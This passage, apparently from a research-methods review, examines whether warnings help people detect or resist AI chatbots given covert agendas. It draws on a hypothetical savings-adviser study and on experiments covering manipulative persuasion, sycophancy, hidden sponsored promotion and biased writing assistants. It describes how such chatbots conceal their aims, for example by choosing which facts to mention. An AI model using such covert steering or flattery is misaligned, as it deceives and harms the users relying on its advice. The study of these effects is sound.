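Two features of the phishing study probably make the warning look more effective than it would be in everyday life. People who know that researchers are testing their ability to spot fraud try to do well and keep fraud in mind for half an hour, unlike someone who saw a public information campaign last month. Participants also sorted one email after another, so they could compare them, as forewarned participants could if they judged twenty chatbots in a row. A saver who talks with one adviser has nothing to compare it with. The savings researchers could at least test the proposed explanation by recording how long people spend on each reply and whether they go back to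 the fees. If a warning raises detection without changing either, a lower criterion is the more likely cause.

### Suspicion and fake videos

Deepfakes, videos that AI has altered or generated to show events that never happened, are the opposite case, because a good one contains little that an ordinary viewer can check. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people short sets of videos. Without a warning, 32.9 percent of those whose set included a deepfake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1 percent of those who saw only genuine videos, so sensitivity was about zero.

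The second of those figures shows why a clean condition is needed. Without it, the researchers might have reported that a third of viewers sensed something wrong with the deepfake, when a third of viewers will report something odd if asked, even if every video is genuine. Researchers who open a covert-agenda study with "Did anything about the adviser seem unusual?" should expect similar false alarms about advisers with no hidden agenda.

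The researchers also warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent selected just the deepfake, and the rest wrongly selected at least one genuine video. Someone who chose a single video at random would be right 20 percent of the time. This is only a rough benchmark, because people could choose more than one video, but it suggests that the warning helped little, if at all. The warning was also unusually strong, because it was true, gave a minimum number of fakes, and referred to five videos that people had in front of them.

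*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments that warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help viewers distinguish manipulated videos from real ones, but made them more likely to disbelieve real videos. A voter who dismisses genuine footage of a politician loses useful information, as does a saver who ignores sound advice about fees because a warning put her on guard.

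Both experiments are a few years old, and deepfakes have changed since. Deepfakes are also an imperfect comparison for chatbots. A deepfake usually shows an event that either happened or didn't, while a chatbot can pursue a hidden goal using only true statements. People can also question a chatbot, but not a video. The central difficulty is still the same when an agenda leaves no visible trace. If forewarned people have only the warning to go on, they can only apply it to every chatbot alike.

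### When a warning could raise sensitivity

Suspicion helped with emails, where careful readers could find the evidence, but not with liars or deepfakes, where most people had no dependable clue to look for. This suggests that a warning's effect on sensitivity depends partly on how much evidence the agenda leaves. In the eBook experiment, the chatbot gave the sponsored book 67 more words than its rivals, a difference users could notice. Instructing it to hide the promotion cut the difference to 29 words and made it far less likely to dismiss the other books with a flat description. A bare warning about a chatbot instructed this way might do little except increase false alarms.

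Nobody has tested this directly, but the savings researchers could. They would need one chatbot that pushes Alder openly enough for an attentive reader to notice, another that hides its preference, and a third with no agenda, each with a forewarned and a naive group. If the explanation is right, the warning should raise d' for the first chatbot and mainly lower the criterion for the second. The study would need six groups and probably several thousand people, given the sample sizes such comparisons require.

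The content of the warning should matter too. Someone who has learned what a slanted comparison looks like knows what to look for even when the slant is mild. The evidence on such training is mixed. The reanalysis of the Bad News game found that players mostly became more skeptical of all headlines. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a newer and much larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2026), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which combined 33 experiments with 37,075 people. It found that teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Because of its size, it deserves more weight than a study of any single game, but almost all of this research uses headlines, posts and videos rather than conversations.

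Recognizing a tactic may still not be enough to judge an adviser correctly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies with 7,286 people, by Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it but didn't help them tell true content from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In a covert-agenda study, a forewarned participant could learn to spot flattery perfectly and still misjudge the adviser, because honest chatbots flatter people too. Scoring should therefore rest on whether she can tell the Alder chatbot from the clean one, not on how many tactics she names.

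## How a warning changes the model's success

A warning could protect people by making them harder to persuade, even if it doesn't make them better at recognizing a covert agenda. The evidence for this effect is mixed. In some experiments, warned people moved at most half as far toward the AI's goal as unwarned people. In others, a warning made no reliable difference to what people believed or chose, even when it lowered their trust in the AI.

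### What older research would predict

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two meta-analyses of psychology experiments on warnings about persuasion. After hearing a persuasive message, people who had been warned generally agreed with it less than those who had not. Before hearing it, however, warned people tended to move toward the position they expected to hear if the subject mattered little to them, perhaps because changing one's mind in advance feels less gullible than giving in later.

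Researchers therefore need to take their first measurement before the warning. A saver who reads that the adviser wants her in Alder might put a little more money into Alder before the chat begins. If the researchers record her "before" split after she reads the warning, they will miss this change. They can measure it separately by asking a random subset of savers to divide the money again after the warning but before the chat.

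Smith and colleagues estimated the likely size of the effect from a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains of forewarning and inoculation (teaching people about manipulation in advance). In that analysis, these methods reduced persuasion by 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. Attitudes toward a policy on a 100-point scale typically have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the reduction would be roughly 9 to 12 points.

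### Experiments in which warnings worked

In the first experiment by Orchinik and Rand, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the general warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, which just missed statistical significance (P = 0.053), and the specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent. This percentage did not vary detectably between topics, or between an AI that used facts and one that appealed to emotions.

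Naming the AI's goal had no detectable effect beyond that of a general warning, but the second experiment was too imprecise to detect a small one. Judging from the test the researchers report, the difference between the two warnings has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, roughly as large as the effect of either warning. The AI also argued for its side from the start, so people who had read only the general warning could soon tell which side it was promoting. Naming the goal might help more with an adviser that does not argue so openly.

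*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found a reduction of similar proportions. Attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position by 12.6 points among people who saw no card, 13.1 among those who saw the identity label, and 6.3 among those who also read about the chatbot's aim and instructions. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label effect below 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out anything larger. The fuller card reduced the shift by 6.8 points (±2.4) compared with no card.

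Everyone knew that the chatbot came from a campaign, so the group without a card was not fully naive. People who thought they were talking to a neutral assistant might have changed their views more, and disclosure might then have prevented more of that change. The experiment therefore shows the added effect of full disclosure on people who already have a hint of the purpose.

Smith and colleagues found the largest reduction. Participants moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief the chatbot was promoting when there were no flags, and 3.3 points when there were. After adjustment for differences between the eight topics, the reduction was 12.1 points, give or take 4. The flags seem to have worked even though the manipulation began three replies before they did.

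The percentages from these experiments are less certain than the differences in points. Smith and colleagues offered each participant topics on which that person had given low ratings of belief and confidence, and the chatbot then tried to raise the belief. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, whatever happens in between. If this accounted for 3 points in each group, the chatbot's real influence would be 12.3 points without flags and 0.3 with them. That is a reduction of 98 percent rather than 78, but the difference is still 12 points.

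Orchinik and Rand's percentage has the same weakness, because their AI usually argued against the participant's first answer. Their warnings made a pooled difference of 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, which sounds much smaller than "half". Researchers should report both figures, since halving a small influence may matter less than reducing a large one by a tenth.

### Experiments in which they did not

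Ibrahim and colleagues tested their banners on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They took their setting from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a less flattering one. A good warning should make participants less sure they were right and more willing to apologize or make amends.

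The two banners that mentioned sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made people rate it as less objective. Participants' belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09, which could be due to chance. Their willingness to make amends barely changed.

The researchers correctly conclude that the warnings did not reliably reduce the AI's influence, but this finding is easy to overstate. They had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and planned to treat a banner as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement that large. Of the four results on influence for these two banners, only the most severe banner's effect on willingness to make amends meets that criterion. For belief in being right, the data are still consistent with improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The evidence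 that the banners lowered trust but not influence is also weak, because drops of 0.11 and 0.09 are hard to distinguish, and the banners may have had weak effects on everything.

The study didn't include a less flattering chatbot for comparison, so its results can't show how much influence there was to remove. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would remove nearly a third of the effect if sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by 0.3, but only a tenth if it raised that belief by 0.9.

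A warning also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in 2026. In two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their text. The suggestions favored one side, and participants' attitudes moved toward it. Most people didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. The researchers tried telling participants about the bias before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

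The eBook experiment falls between the two sets of results. Of the people given a briefing and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 percent chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2 percent of those without them, but the difference was not significant.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How the AI influenced people | What the warning told them | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued about politics | AI can be set up to persuade; some also learned its goal | About half as much change |
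| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Argued for a policy using facts | The chatbot's aim, method and order to conceal | 6.3 points instead of 12.6 |
| Smith and colleagues | Gave personal advice with a harmful aim | Which replies were manipulative, and how | 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side in a quarrel | AI may agree with you when you are wrong | No reliable change |
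| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Suggested words while people wrote | The AI is biased | No reduction |

The identity labels probably failed because people already knew what they disclosed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also cites earlier research on sponsored posts that found disclosure made little difference when the commercial purpose was already obvious. But this explanation doesn't fit the writing assistants. Most of their users didn't know the suggestions were slanted, so the warning gave them new information, yet their attitudes still shifted.

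The writing experiments also count against the idea that warnings protect political opinions but not personal matters, because their participants wrote about social issues. So does Marvel and Ju's (2026) study of political discussions, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels in that study didn't stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in their views. The flags that Smith and colleagues tested, however, worked on personal advice, such as how to manage money.

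Whether the AI makes a case that people can answer fits all five results better. A chatbot that argues for a policy makes claims, and a warned person can look for holes in them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who had read the instructions reported more counterarguing, meaning they looked for flaws or thought of contrary facts as they read. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, so there is little to argue with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot works by making people feel understood and validated, and their banners did not change those feelings. They also cite research in which flattery affected people's behavior even though they recognized it as insincere.

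A writing assistant is also hard to argue with because it chooses which ideas the writer sees. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they never weighed the ones the AI left out. A warned writer who checks every suggestion may find each one reasonable and still end up with a one-sided essay. Besides arguing, the Alder chatbot could influence people in this way by saying far more about calm managers than about fees.

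Another possibility is that people use a warning as an excuse to believe what they already wanted to believe. Orchinik and Rand's AI usually argued against the participant's own view, so participants could resist it without changing their minds, whereas those in the study of quarrels had to admit fault to resist the AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* allows a partial test, because its chatbot argued for the same policy whether or not the participant supported it. If a warning were mainly an excuse, the disclosure should have made opponents of the policy argue back much more than supporters. It increased counterarguing in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so wanting to disagree is probably not the whole explanation.

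The timing of a warning explains little on its own. Orchinik and Rand showed their text once and it worked, while Ibrahim and colleagues kept theirs on the screen throughout and it did not. The flags during the chat produced the largest reduction, but they also named each tactic and marked the phrase that used it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues directly compared a briefing with live alerts, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

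People may also need advice on how to respond to a warning. A writer who is told "The AI is biased" doesn't learn from that how to correct for the bias, whereas a user who sees a highlighted phrase at least knows which words to ignore. None of these experiments randomly assigned advice on how to respond, so its value is still unknown. The savings researchers could test it by giving half of the forewarned savers one more sentence: "Before you decide, ask the adviser for the best case against the fund it recommends."

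The five studies differ in the model, the task, the warning and the measurement, so they can't show which difference matters. Testing the idea about answerable arguments would require a study that varies only the form of influence. One chatbot could argue openly for Alder, and another could promote Alder only by choosing which facts to mention, with the same warning for both. If the idea is right, the warning should reduce the first chatbot's influence much more than the second's.

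### Noticing without resisting

People can know what an AI is trying to do and still be influenced by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who had read a disclosure of the chatbot's aim and instructions still moved 6.3 points toward its position. They also reported feeling little deceived, with an average rating of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.8 for people who saw no disclosure. The disclosure did not significantly increase their anger.

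The warning may have worked despite this remaining movement. The chatbot was told to persuade with facts, and a sensible person may change her mind when a biased source gives her a relevant fact. In the savings study, where Alder is plainly the worse fund, moving toward it after a warning would be harder to defend.

Smith and colleagues also found that flags lowered participants' belief in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. The flags prevented many people from adopting the harmful belief, but participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points out of 100 during the conversation, with or without flags.

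The transcripts show how people behave once they know. Smith and colleagues categorized the 1,927 messages that participants with flags wrote to the chatbot, placing some in more than one category.

| What the participant did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% |
| Disputed the content, for example with a counterexample | 28.4% |
| Redirected the chatbot, for example by asking for other options | 24.0% |
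| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

People were about six times as likely to dispute what the chatbot told them as to ask why it was telling them, so searching the transcripts only for accusations would miss most of the resistance. Those who carried on without resisting in more of their messages tended to move further toward the harmful belief (a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who disputed the content more often moved slightly less. Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably related to how far people moved. Nobody assigned participants to these strategies, so people may have argued more because the chatbot had failed to convince them.

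People can also resist without reporting anything, as some did with the live alerts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested, so a detection rate can overstate or understate how well people are protected. Smith and colleagues add that an interface that warns people but lets them continue may become a "protective honeypot", because its presence reassures them about staying in a conversation they would be better off leaving.

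### Do warned people only say they changed less?

Participants try to work out what a study is about, and a warning gives them a strong clue. Someone who has read that a chatbot will try to change her opinion may report the same opinion when asked again a few minutes later because she doesn't want to look gullible or because she thinks the researchers hope she resisted. Such clues, which psychologists call demand characteristics, could make a warning appear to work when it has changed only what people report.

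Several results suggest that this is not the main explanation. In the writing experiments, the researchers told some participants after they had finished writing that the AI had been biased. This was a clear hint to correct their answers, but their attitudes still showed the AI's influence. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, people who wanted to please the researchers could also have reported less trust in AI after reading that it may manipulate them, but trust fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that informed participants disagreed with the chatbot more often even before anyone asked for their final opinion. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card (an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0), so they didn't just sit through the chat and repeat their first answer.

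Demand could more easily explain some of the changes in how people rate an AI. After eight messages under a banner saying that the chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong, a participant can easily guess the expected answer to "How objective were its responses?" She may not be able to guess the expected answer when asked whether she was right to leave a friend out of a party. If so, part of the gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found between perception and influence exists because the expected answer was easier to guess for some questions than for others.

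A choice with real consequences is better evidence than a slider rating, because people who choose only to make an impression give something up. Orchinik and Rand included such a choice in their first experiment, where participants decided which of two housing organizations should get a $100 donation. They averaged it with four attitude questions and did not report it separately. Separate results would be easy to report and would show whether the warning changed what people did with money as well as what they said.

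Salvi and colleagues recorded real choices twice, the second time after the debriefing, when participants could swap their book for cash. Among unwarned people with the promoting chatbot, who had just learned of the hidden promotion, the share who kept their book fell by 5.2 percentage points. It fell by 5.0 points among people whose briefing and labels had told them about the promotion from the start, and by 3.2 points among those whose chatbot had described every book neutrally. Learning about the hidden promotion therefore seems to have changed few decisions, possibly because many people liked the book they had chosen.

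These choices suggest a smaller benefit from warnings than the attitude studies do, but the eBook experiment differs from those studies in too many ways to attribute the gap to the type of measurement. The savings researchers could compare the two types directly by telling a random half of the savers that they will receive a bonus based on how their chosen fund performs. If the warning protects people as well with real money as with imaginary money, demand effects are an unlikely explanation for its benefit.

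### What a warning does to good advice

None of the five studies in the table above warned people who then used an honest AI. In most of these studies, a warning would therefore score very well even if it made people reject everything an AI told them.

General trust in AI stayed stable, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that their warning was targeted. The data rule out a fall of more than about 2.4 points, which is somewhat reassuring, but people can keep the same overall opinion of AI and still discount the next piece of advice they get from it. The researchers call for tests on AI that persuades people for good ends, such as talking them out of conspiracy theories.

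The flags in the study by Smith and colleagues may have affected opinions of AI assistants beyond the one chatbot. By the end of the debriefing, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen whether or not participants had seen flags, presumably because everyone had learned about the manipulation. But the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen flags.

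Even a chatbot with an agenda can give people accurate information. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made about two checkable factual claims per message. In an earlier experiment with the same persuasion instructions, fact-checking found 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims to be accurate. A person who discounts everything such a chatbot says loses the true claims along with the false ones. After reading the disclosure, participants reported learning somewhat less from the conversation.

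The savings study can measure this downside because it includes forewarned people who use the clean chatbot. Suppose the four groups make the following choices. All the figures are invented, and the naive ones come from the original example.

| | Chose Alder: Alder chatbot | Chose Alder: clean chatbot | Model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 120 of 200 (60%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 25 points |
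| Forewarned | 90 of 200 (45%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 5 points |

The warning reduces the model's success from 25 points to 5, a fall of 80 percent. Only 15 of those 20 points come from people resisting the Alder chatbot. The other 5 come from people ignoring the clean chatbot's sound advice and picking the worse fund. Comparing with a control group normally makes a result more trustworthy, but here it makes this harm look like a benefit. Researchers should publish the choices in all four groups as well as the difference between them.

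Whether such a warning helps savers overall depends on how many advisers have an agenda. If one in ten does, then among 1,000 savers, 100 meet an Alder chatbot and 900 meet a clean one. The warning keeps 15 of the 100 out of Alder but drives 45 of the 900 into it. Because it helps 15% of the first group and harms 5% of the second, it does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of advisers have an agenda. If it harmed only 1% of savers with a clean chatbot, that threshold would fall to one adviser in 16.

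## Which condition is closer to real use

Researchers who leave out the warning usually argue that ordinary users don't get one either. People who open a chatbot for help rarely expect it to manipulate them. Those who do expect manipulation report more agendas and are sometimes influenced less, so a study of people who don't expect it should better predict how the same chatbot would affect the public.

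That conclusion also depends on naive participants having about the same expectations as real users. People who do online studies for a living may be warier than the public, and people who trust a university's chatbot may be less wary.

The experiments on warnings support the claim that suspicion matters. The evidence is clear for whether participants report an agenda and less consistent for how much the AI influences them. The experiments don't show whether users outside the laboratory rarely expect manipulation.

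### How often users are suspicious

A crisis helpline in India provides rare data on suspicion that no researcher prompted. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 of the helpline's WhatsApp conversations for signs that clients suspected they were talking to an AI. It found such suspicion in 1,157 conversations, or 1.5 percent. The share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

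Nearly all of these clients were wrong to suspect an AI. Trained human counselors ran the conversations, and the helpline forbids them to use AI in live chats, though a few may have done so secretly. Clients often became suspicious because of unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long waits. Many conversations also opened with automated messages, which may have caused some of the early suspicions.

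The clients were asking whether they had reached a machine, not whether it had a covert agenda. In 156 conversations, or 0.2 percent of the total, a client who suspected AI also described it as untrustworthy. Most clients presumably thought they were talking to a person and had no reason to give their opinion of AI, so even this figure doesn't show how many chatbot users expect deception.

Suspecting that they are dealing with an AI does not make people resist it either. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their debate opponent was an AI moved further toward the opponent's view than people who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, and some may have decided their opponent was an AI because the arguments were good. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* assigned the labels at random. Almost 95 percent of the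 people told that a political message came from an AI believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them.

In the helpline data, spontaneous suspicion was rare but still tripled within a year. When counselors reassured clients, 55 percent became less suspicious. The counselors' reassurances were true, but a chatbot with a covert agenda could say the same things.

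Surveys find much more distrust. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). That could reflect worries about jobs or privacy as easily as about manipulation.

Survey questions about advertising come closer to asking about a covert agenda. In Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, 63 percent of Americans said adverts would make them trust AI results less. In *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, a survey by the market-research company Zappi, 33 percent worried that AI answers would become biased toward advertisers, and 27 percent worried about commercial influence on recommendations. These answers concern what adverts might do, so they don't show how many people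 think their chatbot is already steering them.

A survey question about bias can also create the suspicion it is meant to measure, as can a direct question after a chat. Someone who ticks "biased toward advertisers" in a survey may not think of it when asking a chatbot about savings the next day. The surveys therefore probably overstate how often people are wary during a conversation, while counts of voiced suspicion understate it.

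Experiments have produced mixed results on how neutral people think chatbots are. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, cites a finding that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and resist them less as a result. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, where every participant talked with a language model, those told it was an AI judged it less neutral than those told it was human, a moderately large difference (0.52 standard deviations).

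DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that most unwarned Americans in their experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political leanings. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party, perhaps because right-wing media had been talking about "woke AI".

So the premise that users rarely expect manipulation probably holds for most conversations, although none of this evidence measures users' expectations directly. The premise is weaker for groups who have heard a particular accusation, and may weaken further as adverts spread.

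### The case for forewarned participants

Some people who deal with AI systems are never naive. An auditor hired to check an AI savings adviser knows from the start that it may favor one fund. She would learn little about her own chances of finding an agenda from a study of naive savers. Her position is closer to that of forewarned savers who know that half of the advisers have one.

Forewarned participants are still a poor substitute for a professional auditor. An auditor testing whether an AI favors one fund can ask the same question fifty times with the funds' names swapped, and may be able to read the system prompt. This should make her better at detecting an agenda than a crowdworker who has read a two-sentence warning. But she may also have checked a hundred honest systems before this one and stopped expecting to find anything. If researchers want to know whether an agenda would get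 past professional reviewers, they should recruit some and let them work as they usually do.

Ordinary users are also hearing more about chatbots. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44 percent of American adults said they had heard a lot about them, up from 28 percent in August 2024. But familiarity doesn't necessarily make people warier, and those who use a chatbot every day for harmless tasks may become less watchful.

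Laws could change expectations more directly. The EU AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which most users already know. The EU's separate rules on political advertising go further and require adverts to name their sponsors. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests them as a model. If a law made chatbots disclose their purpose, users would routinely read something like a specific warning, and forewarned participants would resemble them more closely than naive ones.

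Adverts in chatbots have a less predictable effect. A labeled advert under a reply reminds people that the company sells advertisers access to them. But it may also suggest that everything without a label is impartial, which would make a covert agenda harder to notice. The savings researchers could test this by showing a random half of their naive participants a labeled advert for an unrelated product, such as a kettle, before the adviser mentions either fund.

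Wariness probably also depends on the task. A pollster writing in Fortune (2026) argues that adverts may seem acceptable in a chat about buying something but aggressive in an emotional one, because many users experience chatbots as closer to therapy than to search. If people mostly expect selling where they shop, a naive group discussing running shoes could be much warier than a naive group discussing a divorce, even with the same instructions. Researchers shouldn't assume that results from one task apply to the other.

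Even users who distrust chatbots keep using them. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83 percent of 409 people who used AI to answer questions said they would stay with free versions that carried adverts. So a deployed chatbot will have wary users as well as trusting ones. If wariness works like a warning, a study with only naive participants can't show how well the wary users would detect a covert agenda.

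### What neither condition reproduces

Both naive and forewarned participants know they are in a study. They may assume researchers have checked the chatbot and wouldn't let it harm them, so they may rely on its advice more than they would at home. A cover story about testing a new platform gives naive participants a reason to expect a few faults but not a hidden aim.

Laboratory studies can also remove ordinary ways of checking. In their policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the study's non-profits were invented. A real saver can look up a fund's fee in another tab or ask a relative. A forewarned participant who can't do either has no way to act on their suspicion, so a study like this may understate how much a warning helps.

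Researchers also decide how long participants must talk to the chatbot. Everyone in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had to complete two rounds of conversation before moving on. The researchers point out that people approached by a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. A disclosure might help mostly by persuading people not to start the conversation, and a study that pays participants to have the conversation can't measure that effect.

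The stakes in these studies are usually small. In the DeepMind finance experiment, the American participants had only a $1 bonus at risk. Someone moving her own savings would probably ask more questions and take longer. But an operator with real money to gain might put more effort into pursuing the agenda, so it is unclear whether studies with small stakes exaggerate or understate the danger.

Short conversations probably understate how readily people accept slanted advice from an assistant they know well. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants exchanged three messages with ChatGPT, and those in the DeepMind experiments had at least five exchanges with their chatbot. Someone who remembers a year of good advice from an assistant may accept a slanted recommendation from it that she would question from an unfamiliar one in a survey.

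The participants are also unusual in how often they use AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, recruited 1,035 British and American adults from Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and 72 percent said they used AI frequently or daily. In the Pew survey, about half of American adults didn't use chatbots at all and only a quarter used them daily. The questions differ, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain. The Prolific participants trusted AI for information but were more skeptical about relying on it for advice, so it is hard to say whether they were more or less wary than the public.

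### Rarity and repetition

Covert agendas are probably far more common in these studies than in everyday life. Half of the savings advisers have one, and in many experiments every chatbot does. This affects forewarned participants most, because people need much less evidence to report an agenda when they think agendas are common.

People can also learn from experience that covert agendas are rare. A user who reads a warning in January and then has 200 conversations with no covert agenda learns that suspicion is usually a waste of time, since most of her suspicions will be wrong, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. When she meets a real agenda in June, she may behave much like someone who never read the warning.

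The warning can also lose its effect because people stop reading it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* lists this as a possible limit on its results, since users may get used to a disclosure they see every time. DiGiuseppe and Robison also call for tests in repeated real-world use. Neither experiment measured how quickly the effect fades.

Repeated use also gives people more chances to notice an agenda. Suppose a naive saver has a 20 percent chance of detecting the Alder chatbot's agenda in one conversation. If each conversation were independent, she would have an 89 percent chance of detecting it at least once in ten conversations. The true figure must be lower, because someone who overlooks a sales pitch once will probably overlook it again.

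False alarms add up too. On the same assumption, a naive saver with a 5 percent chance of suspecting an honest adviser in any one conversation has a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten conversations. For a forewarned saver with a false-alarm rate of 22 percent, the chance is 92 percent. People who suspected a tool that often would presumably stop using it or become less suspicious.

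The savings researchers could study rarity and repetition together by inviting people to ten weekly sessions. The adviser would push Alder in the first session for a random half and in the tenth for the rest, and would otherwise be honest. Each person would answer the suspicion questions only once, after the session with the agenda. If a warning given at the start wears off, it should change detection and fund choices less in the tenth session than in the first. The researchers could use naive groups on the same schedule to measure how much growing trust in the adviser contributes. To see whether false alarms also decline, they would need to ask the same questions at each of those two points of some people whose adviser was honest throughout.

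### Matching the condition to the question

Neither condition fully resembles real use, so researchers should choose the one whose participants' expectations match those of the people they want to draw conclusions about.

| Question | Main condition | What makes it more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| How much would this chatbot harm ordinary users? | Naive | Real stakes, ordinary tasks and a measure of how wary comparable users are |
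| Would a public warning help? | Naive and forewarned, with a general warning | A delay of days or weeks between the warning and the chat |
| Would a disclosure rule help? | Naive and forewarned, with the text the rule would require | The freedom to leave, and repeated exposure |
| Would the agenda get past a watchful reviewer? | Forewarned, with a stated chance | Professional reviewers, their usual tools and many honest systems |

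A safety test of a new model usually asks about harm to ordinary users, so its main result should come from naive participants. Testing only forewarned participants could make a dangerous model look safe, because ordinary users won't have been warned about a covert agenda.

An extreme result in one condition can still support a conclusion about the other. If most naive people notice an agenda and few accuse the clean chatbot, a watchful reviewer should have little trouble finding it. If forewarned people who know the odds can't tell the two chatbots apart, unwarned users are unlikely to do better. Less extreme results are harder to transfer. Naive people may miss an agenda because they never thought to look for one, so their failure can't support a claim that the agenda would also fool an auditor.

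### Estimating the effect on a mixed public

A real public contains both wary and unwary users, so a researcher may want a single estimate that covers both. If a share w of users is wary, and wary people respond like forewarned participants, the expected shift is:

average shift = (1 − w) × unwarned shift + w × warned shift

In the British experiment on chatbot disclosures, the shift was 12.6 points among unwarned participants and 6.3 among warned ones. If 10 percent of users are wary, the estimated shift in real use is 0.9 × 12.6 + 0.1 × 6.3, or about 12.0 points. If half are wary, it is about 9.5. Each extra 10 percentage points of wary users lowers the estimate by only about 0.6 points, so a researcher who thinks few users are wary doesn't need to know the exact share.

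Detection and false-alarm rates combine in the same way. With the savings study's second set of invented figures and w at 50 percent, the detection rate is 35 percent and the false-alarm rate is 13.5 percent.

The formula assumes that natural wariness has the same effect as an experimental warning, which is doubtful. The British participants had just read a detailed disclosure about one chatbot, while a wary member of the public may have only a vague sense that AI can't be trusted.

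DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect of vague wariness. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT argue for the view most economists hold. Some participants first read a notice that AI systems may still show bias despite efforts to prevent it and are best treated as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The notice had no detectable effect on persuasion, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 17 percent. A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party reduced persuasion by 23 percent, and a version that added the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive reduced it by 28 percent.

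The table shows how much this affects the British figures. The lower row assumes that natural wariness reduces the shift by a sixth, which is about the largest reduction consistent with the data on the vague notice.

| Share of users who are wary | 10% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wariness works like the full disclosure | 12.0 points | 10.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Wariness removes a sixth of the shift | 12.4 points | 11.9 points | 11.5 points |

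Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning also left out the AI's goal and still reduced persuasion. But their warning told people that somebody could instruct a model to manipulate them, while the notice about bias described a flaw that developers were trying to fix. A survey meant to estimate w should therefore ask whether people think a chatbot might be working for someone else. If it asked whether they think chatbots make mistakes, it would count many people whose caution may do little to protect them.

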